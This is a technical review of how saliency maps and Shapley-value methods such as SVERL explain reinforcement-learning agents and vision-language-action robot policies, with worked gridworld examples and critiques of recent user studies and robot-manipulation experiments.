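In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people with no AI training how an agent played a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, bars showing the kinds of reward the agent expected from each action, or both. The researchers made the maps by changing properties of the objects in the game, for example by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy.

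At 14 points in the game, participants predicted which of four targets the agent would attack, and at the end they described how it made decisions. Only the group that saw both maps and bars gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw only the game. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw maps with everyone who did not, the maps had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Prediction results varied greatly between situations. At three of the 14 points, people with both maps and bars did worst and people with neither did best. Some participants found the amount of information confusing.

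*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a similarly mixed result for an image classifier explained with layer-wise relevance propagation maps. The maps helped people notice some of the features that affected the classifier, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

### Identifying an agent's goal

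*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to achieve. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life quickly. Each question showed a game situation with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and participants chose one of the four goals. The 100 participants answered four questions for each type of explanation.

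With SARFA maps, participants chose the right goal 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, a difference small enough to be chance. For every goal, their most common answer was wrong. For example, they most often thought that the agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. They felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 SARFA answers, but only 23.9% of these were correct. Participants did best with a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, answering correctly 53.0% of the time.

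The maps may have been faithful despite the low accuracy, because SARFA explains a single action, whereas the question was about the goal of the whole game. A ghost can be equally important to an agent that wants to avoid it and one that wants to run into it, so a correct map may look much the same for both. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE share this limitation, since viewers can't tell an agent's goal from importance scores for one action. But the accuracy of 22.5% applies only to SARFA in this task. Towers and colleagues also note that some participants found the explanations or the task confusing.

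### Recent work with LIME and SHAP

Little of this research uses LIME or SHAP. Saulières lists 13 works that explain agents' actions with SHAP and three that use LIME. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included user studies.

*ReShap* (2026) combines SHAP with a human study, but its participants don't judge image masks. SHAP scores 16 features that a network extracts from each stack of frames. Participants use the simpler policy, which copies the agent, to work out which action the agent would take. They also watch clips of both policies and rate how much they trust each one. Like the comparison of game scores described earlier, their answers test the simpler policy more than the SHAP values.

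*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work in which perturbation maps of Atari agents became more like human gaze patterns as the agents improved. This similarity makes a map more plausible to people, but an agent can play well while using parts of the screen that people ignore. Changing those parts in the game and measuring the effect on the agent's play would test a map more directly.

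## Theory of sequential decisions: explaining an action and explaining a return

An explanation can be correct about an agent's action and still mislead about its return, the total reward from now until the end of the episode. Suppose an agent at a junction turns left if a light is on and right if it is off. The light is on half the time, both corridors reach the goal in ten steps, and each step gives a reward of −1. When the agent sees that the light is on, it turns left with probability 1. If the light's state is unknown, the best estimate of the probability of turning left is 0.5. The light accounts for the whole difference, so a correct saliency map for "left" marks only the light. But the return is −10 in either corridor, so the light contributes nothing to it.

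Covering the lamp would not lower the agent's return as long as the agent still entered one of the corridors, but a viewer might conclude from the map that the agent needs the light to do well. The opposite mistake, overlooking something that does affect the return, is more dangerous. If seeing an obstacle raises the probability of braking from 0.95 to 1, a map of braking gives the obstacle only 0.05. If failing to brake loses 100 points, seeing the obstacle raises the expected return by 5 points. A ranking by effect on the action would make the light ten times as important as the obstacle, although only the obstacle affects the return.

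### The quantities that SVERL divides

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, developed a framework that keeps these explanations apart. They call it SVERL, short for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, extended it and named its targets behaviour, outcome and prediction. Each has its own function to divide among the features of a state, such as an agent's coordinates:

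| Explanation | What the features share | What hiding a feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The probability of an action in this state | The agent's choice |
| Outcome | The return the agent gets from this state | The choice, and through it the return |
| Prediction | An estimate of that return | Only the estimate |

Let s be the state, C the set of features that remain known, and S a state drawn from those the agent visits, in proportion to how often it visits them. For an action a, the behaviour function is

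π̃(C) = E[π(S, a) | S has the same values as s on C]

This is the average probability of the action over all visited states with the same values for the known features. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy that uses only those features comes closer to the original policy in mean squared error.

The outcome function is the expected return from s when the agent acts on the partial information every time it is in s, using the probabilities π̃(C), and follows its normal policy everywhere else. The prediction function averages an existing value estimate v̂ in the same way as the behaviour function averages the policy:

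v̂(C) = E[v̂(S) | S has the same values as s on C]

In all of these cases, the Shapley values add up to the function's value with every feature known minus its value with none known.

### A gridworld with two coordinates

Both papers use a small gridworld with five states, where the features are the coordinates x and y. States 2, 3 and 4 form a column that leads north to the goal, and state 1 lies to the west of state 2. The agent loses one point for each move, including impossible moves that leave it where it is, and gains ten for reaching the goal. It starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. It goes East from state 1 and North from the others, and never visits the fifth state. Its return is therefore 6 from state 1 and 7 from state 2.

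When both coordinates are hidden in state 1, the agent goes East with probability 1/7 and North with probability 6/7, because it makes one in seven of its decisions in state 1. It can't go North from there, so it needs seven attempts on average to reach state 2. Its expected return is −7 + 7 = 0.

If the agent knows only y, it could be in state 1 or state 2. It visits state 2 twice as often, so it goes East with probability 1/3, needs three attempts on average, and gets −3 + 7 = 4. If it knows only x, it must be in state 1, so it goes East at once and gets 6. The Shapley values for the return are

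- x: ½ · [(6 − 0) + (6 − 4)] = 4
- y: ½ · [(4 − 0) + (6 − 6)] = 2

We calculated the rest of this table from the same description of the gridworld:

| What the features share | x in state 1 | y in state 1 | x in state 2 | y in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen action | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| Return | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Predicted return | −1.19 | −0.52 | 0.31 | −1.02 |

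In state 1, x gets eight times as much credit as y for the action but only twice as much for the return. Learning y raises the probability of East only from 1/7 to 1/3, but this avoids four wasted moves. Raising the probability from 1/3 to 1 avoids only two more. A map of action probabilities can therefore understate the importance of a feature that prevents most of the wasted moves.

In state 2, y has a negative value for the return. An agent given y without x is more likely to treat the state as state 1 and try to go East, which is worse than having no information.

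### The case against reading a value map as behaviour

The bottom row of the table shows SHAP-style attributions for a value network. In state 1, both coordinates have negative attributions because they show that the agent is as far from the goal as it ever gets. Yet both make the right action more likely and raise the return. Anyone who read this row as an explanation of behaviour would conclude that the coordinates made the agent's move less likely.

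This happens because a value function is defined for an agent that keeps acting with full information. Hiding a feature makes the forecast less certain but never changes what the agent does. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with an even simpler gridworld, in which the best action is North in every state. Neither coordinate affects the action or the return. But the Q-value of North is 8 in the lower two states and 9 in the upper two, so y receives an attribution of −0.5 in the lower states. Knowing the row helps an observer predict how far away the goal is, but the agent would go North without knowing the row.

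A value map can also be blank when the policy depends heavily on what it sees. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every state has a value of zero. Beechey and colleagues analyse a position where the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. Explaining the return gives those two marks the highest scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. Explaining the predicted return gives all nine squares a score of zero.

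The same clue can have contributions of opposite sign. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent must find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. Beechey and colleagues find that this clue contributes positively to the next guess and to the return, because it narrows the possible codes. It contributes negatively to the prediction, because two codes remain, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

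Several groups have applied SHAP to the value functions of controllers for power grids and traffic lights. According to the 2025 paper, their results explain only a forecast of the return. The 2023 paper goes further and concludes that Shapley values of a value function have no relation to the agent's behaviour or performance. This conclusion is convincing for a state-value or a single Q-value, but too broad for a DQN, which picks its action by comparing Q-values. Subtracting the map of one action's Q-value from another's explains the difference in Q-value that decides between them. In the gridworld where North is always best, East is worse than North by exactly one point in every state, so a map of this difference correctly gives both coordinates zero.

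Applying SHAP to the chosen action causes a different problem when the software treats the action as a number. If left is 0, stay is 1 and right is 2, averaging left and right gives "stay", an action the agent chose in neither case. Explaining the probability of each action avoids this.

Even a correct map of the best action's probability can rank features wrongly for the return, because it doesn't show how the probabilities of the other actions change. In another gridworld from 2023, feature x contributes more than feature y to the probability of the best action in one state, but the two contribute equally to the return because knowing x also makes the worst action more likely.

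### What stands in for a hidden feature

SVERL fills in hidden features with values from states that the agent visits and that match the visible features. This avoids impossible inputs, such as a Breakout frame with a grey square in it, but it can give credit to features that the policy doesn't use.

Beechey and colleagues describe a car that reads an arrow and a distance from a sign at each of two junctions. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Suppose the car's program uses only the arrow, so covering the distance would not change the car's behaviour. SVERL still gives the arrow and the distance 0.25 each for the right turn at the first junction, because an observer could work out the turn from either.

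The SHAP software instead fills in each hidden feature without regard to the visible ones. The arrow then gets 0.5 and the distance zero. However, this requires running the policy on a sign that points right and shows 2 miles, and no such sign exists.

The 2025 paper favours filling in hidden features from matching states, arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret and that neural networks usually make some use of every input. The second argument is weak if the aim is to learn what a policy depends on, because a network may use the distance only very slightly and SVERL would still credit it as much as the arrow. Filling in features independently separates the two cases, but it gives the network unfamiliar inputs. Neither method suits every purpose, so anyone presenting an explanation needs to state which one they used.

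The car also gives a more realistic version of the light example. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the return is 8 whatever the car can see, and both features get zero credit for it. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map, and the return falls from 9 to 4 without the sign. If the car uses only the arrow when part of the sign is missing, the arrow gets credit for all 5 points.

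### From one state to a whole episode

SVERL's outcome values hide features only in the state being explained. In an image-based game, a state is more or less a single frame, and an agent that can't see the ball in one frame can usually correct its course in the next. The ball's contribution to the return from that frame may therefore be close to zero, even though the agent would lose quickly if it never saw the ball.

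Beechey and colleagues also define a global version, which hides the same features in every state. In the five-state gridworld, we calculate that an agent starting in state 2 loses 0.17 points if its coordinates are hidden only in that state, but 0.5 points if they are hidden in every state. In practice, measuring the global version means re-running episodes with part of the input removed.

Averaging maps over an episode is no substitute for explaining the return. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour contributions for a given action always average to zero over the states the agent visits, when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it. In the gridworld, x contributes 0.76 to the probability of East in state 1, −0.24 in state 2, and −0.07 in each of states 3 and 4. With weights of 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7, these cancel exactly, because each contribution measures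 a departure from the agent's average behaviour, and departures from an average sum to zero. The same holds for predictions. Averaging the sizes of the contributions avoids the cancellation but does not show whether a feature made the action more or less likely.

People can also invent a plausible reason for a wrong value. In the taxi game, an agent must pick up a passenger and take them to a destination, and it loses ten extra points for trying to pick someone up in the wrong place. The 2023 paper reported that the taxi's y-coordinate mattered more for the return than its x-coordinate, and explained that an agent that knew only x might attempt a pick-up in the wrong row. The 2025 paper reports that the values for x and y had accidentally been swapped, and that x matters more. The original explanation covered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over. Beechey and colleagues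 therefore recommend treating such interpretations as hypotheses that need separate testing.

### The cost and accuracy of the approximations

Exact SVERL values require every combination of features and an average over every state, so the number of terms in one explanation grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states, for n features. A small version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states needs about 14,000 terms. The largest version that Beechey and Şimşek tested has 36 features and at least 280 billion states, which would require about 2 × 10²² terms.

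FastSVERL, their approximation, replaces these sums with trained networks. In addition to the network that predicts Shapley values, described earlier, it uses one to estimate the agent's behaviour when some features are hidden. It needs another to explain outcomes, because the return depends on what happens after the agent acts on partial information. Learning that return separately for each state and each set of hidden features would be impractical, so FastSVERL trains one value network that takes the state being explained and the set of known features as additional inputs.

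In the small Mastermind game, where exact values are available, the mean squared error of all these networks fell below 0.01. This corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.1, which could hide the contribution of y to the action in the gridworld above. Errors also accumulate, as a network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

The number of training updates grew with the number of states but hardly at all with the number of features. To explain the agent's behaviour in the largest Mastermind game, the two networks needed about 1.9 million updates in total. Training converged reliably, but Beechey and Şimşek point out that convergence doesn't measure accuracy. Nobody can compute the exact values for a game of this size, and the Shapley network only learns to explain the other network's estimates. The largest version for which it was practical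 to compute exact behaviour and prediction values had 15 features and just over 100,000 states. There is no record of computing time or hardware for the experiments, so the number of updates is the only available measure of how much computation training required.

A variant skips the behaviour network. For each update, it draws a single visited state that matches the visible features and uses the agent's action probability in that state. The estimates are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, the variant halved total training time and was about as accurate as training on exact values.

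Explaining an agent that is still learning takes more computation. When the explanation networks received one or two updates for each update of the agent, their errors jumped whenever the agent's policy changed quickly. With 10 or 50 updates, the errors stayed fairly low.

None of these experiments involves images. Grouping an Atari agent's 28,224 input values into a 7 × 7 grid would leave 49 regions, not many more than the 36 features of the largest Mastermind game. The 2023 paper also suggests grouping features to make SVERL easier to interpret in vision or robotics. But grouping doesn't reduce the number of states, which was the main reason SVERL needed so much computation.

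Images also make it hard to find matching states. When the ball's region is hidden, SVERL needs other visited frames with the same bricks, paddle and score. A recording will often contain only one such frame, the original, with the ball in its original place. Hiding the ball would then change nothing, so the ball would get no credit. A network can avoid this by generalising from similar frames, but its accuracy depends on how well it predicts what the hidden region might contain. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that stored experience covers a high-dimensional state space only sparsely, and suggest learning a model of the states the agent visits. Until someone builds and tests such a model for images, SVERL is more useful for deciding what an image explanation should measure than for producing one.

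### Near-ties between actions

A policy that takes the highest-scoring action can switch actions after a tiny change in the input if its top two actions have almost the same score. This switch can reverse the whole explanation.

In this example with made-up figures, a Breakout agent chooses between left and right. The explained output is the chosen action's margin over the other action, which is zero when both the ball and the paddle are hidden. In frame 1, the ball contributes 0.60 towards left and the paddle contributes 0.58 towards right, so the agent chooses left by a margin of 0.02. In frame 2, the ball contributes 0.58 towards left and the paddle contributes 0.59 towards right, so the agent chooses right by a margin of 0.01.

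| Map | Ball | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1, left (chosen) | 0.60 | −0.58 |
| Frame 2, left | 0.58 | −0.59 |
| Frame 2, right (chosen) | −0.58 | 0.59 |

If we explain whichever action the agent chose, the ball changes from strong support to strong opposition between the two frames, and the squared distance between the two maps, summed over both regions, is 2.76. If we explain left in both frames, the distance is only 0.0005. The policy depends on the ball and the paddle in nearly the same way in both frames, so almost all of the difference comes from explaining a different action.

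Both maps of frame 2 are correct. The reversal does not mean that the agent now evaluates the ball differently or that the method is unstable. Computing the map of the old action in the new frame shows why the map reversed, and for a DQN this takes no extra runs. Displaying the margin next to the map also helps, because with a margin of 0.02 the next map may look very different.

The explanation also depends on which output is explained. A greedy policy's choice, recorded as 1 for left and 0 for right, jumps from 1 to 0 when the margin of left over right falls by only 0.03, from 0.02 to −0.01. The choice can also jump for masked versions of the frame whose margins are close to zero. Maps of the margin itself therefore change more gradually, as long as the action being explained stays the same.

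If the Q-values are accurate, two actions with nearly equal Q-values lead to almost the same return, so the map explaining the action may change most abruptly where the choice matters least. But Q-values are estimates, and two actions with equal estimates may have very different consequences. Neither the action map nor the return map would show this.

### Separating real change from sampling noise

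Maps of consecutive frames also differ because each uses its own random masks. One can subtract this part if the draws for the two frames are independent. Let M₁ and M₂ be the two maps, μ₁ and μ₂ the means they would have over infinitely many repeated runs, and V₁ and V₂ their sampling variances, summed over all regions. Then

E‖M₁ − M₂‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + V₁ + V₂

The formula follows from writing each map as its mean plus a random error and expanding the square. The errors average zero, so the terms that multiply an error by the difference between the means also average zero. The errors are independent, so their product averages zero too. This leaves the squared difference between the means plus the two variances. The formula also holds for a biased method, because the means need not be the correct importance scores.

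For example, if the mean squared distance between two frames' maps is 0.05 and each frame has a sampling variance of 0.02, the real change is

0.05 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.01

Four fifths of the observed difference is noise, since two runs on the same frame already differ by 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 on average. Averaging ten runs for each frame would reduce each variance to 0.002 and the expected distance to 0.014, most of which would be real.

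The formula describes an average over repeated runs. A single pair of maps might have a squared distance of only 0.03, and subtracting the noise would then give −0.01, which is impossible for a squared distance. A negative result means that the estimate is too noisy and more runs are needed. With two independent runs per frame, one can also avoid the subtraction. One computes the difference between the frames' maps twice, once from the first run of each frame and once from the second, then multiplies the two differences region by region and adds up the products. Because the noise in the two differences is independent, this sum averages to the real squared change.

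If both frames use the same masks, the errors are no longer independent, and the formula needs another term, −2C, where C is the covariance of the errors summed over the regions. With C = 0.015, the expected distance in the example falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Subtracting the full 0.04 of noise from that would give −0.02.

More masks would not remove the change that remains after the correction. This change can come from a difference in how the policy depends on the image, but also from a switch to another action or a new set of superpixels. Keeping the action and the regions fixed removes the last two causes. A small total can also include a large change in one region. On a 7 × 7 grid, a total squared change of 0.01 could mean that every region shifted by about 0.014, or that only the ball's region shifted, by 0.1.

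The benchmarks described earlier don't measure how much LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE maps change between consecutive frames of a game or a robot's video. The closest measure is the sensitivity score of Zuo and colleagues, which compares maps of slightly altered copies of one frame.

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) compares LIME and SHAP with TRACE, a system that logs a robot's decisions, on "temporal continuity", the share of a period for which a log contains recorded decisions. TRACE scores 99%, while LIME and SHAP score 0% because they don't keep a log from one decision to the next. These scores don't measure whether LIME and SHAP maps flicker. Temel tested TRACE in a simulated warehouse but estimated the figures for LIME and SHAP from their design, without running them.

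## Experiments that re-run robot policies with inputs removed

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a cup, and hiding the handle in one camera image makes the policy move the gripper 5 mm too far left. A saliency map of that movement should mark the handle as important. But the next image shows the gripper out of place. If the policy halves the error with each new image, the gripper is within 0.2 mm of the right position five images later, and the robot still picks up the cup. A small error can also grow if it takes the arm into positions the policy handles less well. If the error increases by 20% with each image, 1 mm becomes 38 mm after 20 images.

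Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE maps, which explain the output for a single frame, a closed-loop test can distinguish these cases because it measures whether the robot completes the task.

Four studies from 2026 are relevant to this difference in VLA policies, but none runs LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE in its original form. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park) tests the assumption that immediate sensitivity shows what a task needs. *Embodied Interpretability* makes maps with a variant of RISE and tests them mostly on recorded frames. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues) hides objects and measures task success, while *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues) uses immediate sensitivity to train a better policy. Helmboldt used LIME and RISE in the closed-loop games described earlier, but on a Breakout agent.

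### Removing one input during one phase

In September 2026, Kim and Park posted a study of OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that controls a simulated robot arm, on 30 tasks from the manipulation benchmark LIBERO. The policy's four inputs are an outside view of the scene, a view from a camera on the wrist, measurements of the arm's state, and a written instruction. It produces eight movements at a time, so the robot can't correct an error until it has finished all eight.

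An input may matter only during part of a task. Kim and Park therefore recorded one successful run of each task and divided it into phases at the moments when the robot's movements changed. For each component of the movement, such as the opening of the gripper, they compared the averages before and after a candidate moment:

C = √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) · |average before − average after|

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of time steps before and after the candidate, and the averages are measured in standard deviations of the component. A candidate can be a boundary only if C is above 5. If the gripper is open for 50 steps and closed for the next 50, the averages differ by two standard deviations and C is 10. Kim and Park then moved each boundary to the nearest step at which the policy receives new inputs. Half of the tasks had five phases, and the others had three, four or six.

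Each combination of a phase and an input is a block, so a task with four phases has 16 blocks. To remove the wrist camera in phase 2, for example, the software replaces the wrist image with an average image throughout that phase. It also uses an average to replace the arm's state, and it uses empty text to replace the instruction. All other inputs come from the altered run, not from the recording, so if the robot knocks over a bowl in phase 2, the images in phase 3 show the fallen bowl.

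Kim and Park then divided the success rate among the blocks using Shapley values. The formula is the same as before, except that blocks replace regions and v(S) is the probability that the robot completes the task when only the blocks in S are intact. SVERL's outcome values also divide up a result, but they hide features in a single state instead of a whole phase.

To estimate the Shapley values, Kim and Park drew 128 random orders of the blocks. For each order, they started with every block replaced and restored the blocks one at a time, running a full episode at the start and after each restoration. A block gets a credit of 1 if restoring it turns failure into success, −1 if restoring it turns success into failure, and 0 if the result stays the same. Its estimated Shapley value is its average credit across the orders. With 16 blocks, each order takes 17 episodes, so all 128 take 2,176.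 Full enumeration would need the success rates of 65,536 combinations. With 20 blocks, the most common number, sampling takes 2,688 episodes and full enumeration would need success rates for about a million combinations.

### How precise the estimates are

Nobody knows the exact Shapley values for the LIBERO tasks, so Kim and Park checked their sampling on a small artificial game whose exact values they could compute. They tried three versions, including one where blocks from different times depended on each other, and repeated each test 64 times. With 128 sampled orders, the average error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the true ranking was above 0.89 in all three versions.

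An error of 0.03 would be large on a LIBERO task, because the values for a task add up to at most 1, so 20 blocks average at most 0.05. With 128 sampled orders, a block that turns failure into success in 10% of them and never does the opposite has a standard error of √(0.1 · 0.9 / 128), or about 0.027. The method can therefore find a few dominant blocks, but the ranking of the minor ones is uncertain.

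The artificial game also has no camera images, so it can't show whether an average image is a good substitute for a missing one.

### Ranking by task success and by immediate change

The main comparison uses closed-loop versions of the deletion and insertion tests. For deletion, Kim and Park replaced the one to five top-ranked blocks, re-ran the task, and measured how much the success rate fell. Higher deletion scores are better here, unlike in the deletion test described earlier, because they measure the drop in success. For insertion, they kept only the top-ranked blocks and measured how much success returned. The table gives areas under the curve, averaged over the 30 tasks, with 95% intervals.

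| How the blocks are ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over all phases | 0.810 (0.746 to 0.861) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.163) |
| Shapley values within one phase, other phases intact | 0.796 (0.743 to 0.846) | 0.082 (0.035 to 0.144) |
| Loss of success when only this block is replaced | 0.780 (0.697 to 0.851) | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035) |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 (0.548 to 0.777) | 0.030 (0.002 to 0.062) |
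| Random | 0.278 (0.228 to 0.325) | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.009) |

The full Shapley ranking beat the ranking by immediate change on both tests. Both methods ran on the same tasks, and the intervals for the within-task differences exclude zero, even though some of the intervals in the table overlap.

Ranking inputs by immediate change still closed about three quarters of the gap between random ranking and the full Shapley ranking on deletion, but only about a quarter on insertion. This suggests that immediate change often identifies an input the robot can't do without, but is much worse at identifying a set of inputs that is enough to complete the task.

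The insertion scores are low for every method because the test is severe. In a task with 20 blocks, 15 are still replaced even at the last step, and the robot rarely succeeds. Ranking blocks by the loss from replacing each one alone did particularly badly, probably because two blocks that can substitute for each other both rank low.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards Shapley values, because they are computed from closed-loop runs with average images, and the tests use the same kind of runs and the same images. But the ranking is supposed to explain task success, so the result is still evidence that immediate sensitivity is an incomplete guide to it.

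Kim and Park acknowledge that using all phases together brought no clear gain over the simpler ranking within single phases. They keep the full version because it lets them study how an input in one phase affects the need for another input later.

### Other replacement values and changes between phases

Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy camera images in place of the average image. Rank correlations between pairs of these four settings ranged from 0.734 to 0.816, and the average overlap of the three top-ranked blocks ranged from 0.857 to 0.933. This is fairly good agreement, given that each ranking also contains sampling error. However, as the study describes them, the settings differ only in the camera images. The arm's state and the instruction, which make up half of the blocks, have the same replacement in all four, so agreement is more likely.

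In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between phases. On tasks that required choosing the right object, the wrist camera mattered more at the start and the outside camera towards the end. On tasks where the instruction determines the goal, the instruction mattered most early on. Some of the changes in the most important input may be due to sampling error, and repeating the analysis with new random orders would show how many. Still, a single map averaged over a whole episode could hide such differences.

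These results apply to one policy in simulation, with one starting position and one reference run per task. They also cover only whole inputs, so a high value for the wrist camera doesn't show whether the policy needs the gripper, the object or the table edge in that picture. The same method could in principle answer this, but it would require many episodes. With five phases, two cameras and a 7 × 7 grid on each image, a task would have 490 camera blocks, and 128 orders would take 62,848 episodes.

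### Recovery after a lost input

A later input can sometimes make up for an earlier one. If the wrist camera fails while the arm approaches a bowl, the outside camera may let the robot find the bowl afterwards. Kim and Park measured this by comparing how much a later block adds in two situations:

interaction = gain from the later block with the earlier one intact − gain with the earlier one replaced

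A negative interaction means the later block helps more when the earlier one is missing. In the 1,046 pairs with a negative interaction, the later block added 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier one was intact and 0.082 when it was missing, or 3.3 times as much. But Kim and Park selected these pairs for their negative interactions, so the second figure had to be higher, even if some of those interactions were negative by chance.

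New runs on a smaller selection of pairs provide better evidence. The average interaction was −0.066 (interval −0.106 to −0.029) for the 38 pairs selected for strongly negative values, 0.006 for the 60 selected for values near zero, and 0.182 for the 52 with strongly positive values. So some later inputs do compensate for earlier ones, but more often an early input makes a later one more useful.

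Kim and Park also distinguished recovery of the arm's path from recovery of the task. The path recovers if the later input brings the arm closer to where it was at the same moment in an intact run. The task recovers if, after the earlier input is lost, the later input raises the success rate by more than it would in an intact run. The table covers pairs where the loss had already moved the arm off its path, with 32 runs for each condition.

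| Interaction between the two inputs | Path recovers | Task recovers | Both recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Negative | 22.9% | 81.3% | 18.8% |
| Near zero | 50.0% | 18.8% | 6.3% |

In 62.5% of the pairs with a negative interaction, the task recovered but the path did not. The average distance from the original path in this group grew from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm. The path recovered most often in the group with almost no interaction, so a return to the path is a poor indicator of whether a later input saved the task.

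The 81.3% is the share of pairs that met the criterion, not a success rate, and any increase in success counted, however small. The definition of task recovery is also nearly the same as that of a negative interaction, so a high figure is to be expected in this group. Because Kim and Park compared positions at the same moment, a robot that followed the original path a little late would count as having left it. Even so, the results show why a large change in movement does not reliably indicate failure.

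### The Interventional Significance Score

The score proposed in *Embodied Interpretability* measures immediate changes in movement, using RISE's random masks on a 7 × 7 grid. With N masks mₖ, the importance of a pixel i is

S(i) = (1 / (N(1 − p))) · Σ ‖aₖ − a*‖² · (1 − mₖ(i))

Here p is the probability of keeping a cell, a* is the original movement and aₖ is the movement with mask k. RISE averages the output over the masks that show a pixel, whereas this score averages the change in movement over the masks that hide it. The method also blurs hidden areas instead of blacking them out.

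It shares two weaknesses with RISE. One is that irrelevant regions get positive scores, because they are often hidden together with relevant ones. In the Breakout example, if we treat the score for "left" as the movement and set p = 0.3, as in the experiments, the ball gets 0.60, the paddle 0.56 and the irrelevant scoreboard 0.49. As the paper points out, subtracting a constant would leave the ranking unchanged, but a viewer of the heatmap might still think the scoreboard matters.

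The other weakness is that the masks hide some pixels more often than others. In the experiments, a given pixel is hidden by 70 of the 100 masks on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the scores of two equally important cells would differ by around 9% just because one was hidden more often.

The researchers chose 100 masks and p = 0.3 because this setting gave the smallest average change in the action, 0.0037. With the same p, the average change was 0.0055 for 50 masks and 0.0053 for 200. This comparison doesn't show whether the maps are stable. If these are plain averages over masks, their expected value doesn't depend on the number of masks, so they can't show how many are enough. The paper also calls p the "mask ratio" in this comparison, so it isn't entirely clear whether each mask hid 70% of the image or 30%.

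### Fidelity and generalisation

The experiments used π0.5, a VLA policy from the company Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned on 18 simulated tasks. To test fidelity, the researchers changed the texture or shape of irrelevant parts of recorded images, or covered them with blurred patches, in 1,000 episodes. They then checked whether the map changed most where the action changed most:

| Type of map | Correlations for the three kinds of edit |
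|---|---|
| Interventional Significance Score | 0.78, 0.64, 0.72 |
| Attention scores | 0.64, 0.49, 0.56 |
| Token norms | 0.47, 0.33, 0.40 |

Attention scores measure how much the image encoder draws on each image patch, and token norms measure the size of the encoder's output for each patch. Neither uses the policy's movements. The Interventional Significance Score has an advantage in this test because it averages changes in those movements. *Embodied Interpretability* doesn't compare the score with RISE, LIME or KernelSHAP, so the correlations don't show whether the changes to RISE improved the method. They also don't show which regions the robot needs to complete a task, because it never acts on the edited images.

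In a separate stability test, the researchers added noise to irrelevant regions and compared the maps from before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern. The score was 0.995, compared with 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for token norms. These values are hard to interpret because cosine similarity is high for any two maps with a large constant part. In our Breakout example, the map with values 0.60, 0.56 and 0.49 has a similarity of 0.997 to a completely flat map.

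Generalisation is linked to the share of the most important pixels that lie on things irrelevant to the task, such as the background or distracting objects, whose outlines come from the simulator. Across 41 tasks, 23 of them new to the policy, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate in ordinary closed-loop runs. The policy tended to fail more on tasks where its movements were more sensitive to irrelevant things.

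The correlation of −0.77 is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove a cause. It is also the strongest result from the five cut-offs for "most important" that the researchers tried. The calculation counts each task five times, once per random seed, although many tasks had nearly identical success rates across seeds. The policy succeeded on 59% of runs on familiar tasks and only 24% on new ones, so part of the correlation may reflect that difference. Calculating the correlation within each group would help show how much. The researchers recommend the score for offline analysis because a map from 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, while running the policy once takes 0.079 seconds.

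### Hiding the target, the gripper and the background

Shi and colleagues hid chosen parts of the camera images throughout an episode and measured task success on four sets of LIBERO tasks. They filled the hidden area with the background colour, black, or a coarse mosaic. The main comparison covers π0.5, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT (the policy Kim and Park studied). Without masks, their average success rates were 86.6%, 69.5% and 96.2%. Each cell gives the drop in success rate, in percentage points, for background colour, black and mosaic, in that order.

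| Hidden part | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76.5 / 45.9 / 29.2 | 47.8 / 16.3 / 13.9 | 60.3 / 47.3 / 18.5 |
| Gripper | 52.9 / 6.7 / 12.5 | 52.3 / 8.7 / 34.5 | 3.1 / 1.6 / −0.4 |
| Whole robot | 56.3 / 14.5 / 18.6 | 69.4 / 66.0 / 66.9 | 18.4 / 8.8 / 4.2 |
| Robot without gripper | 7.0 / 4.9 / 2.5 | 46.5 / 47.8 / 39.6 | 5.0 / 4.4 / 1.8 |
| Background | – / 25.3 / 7.8 | – / 30.0 / 2.8 | – / 27.1 / 4.9 |

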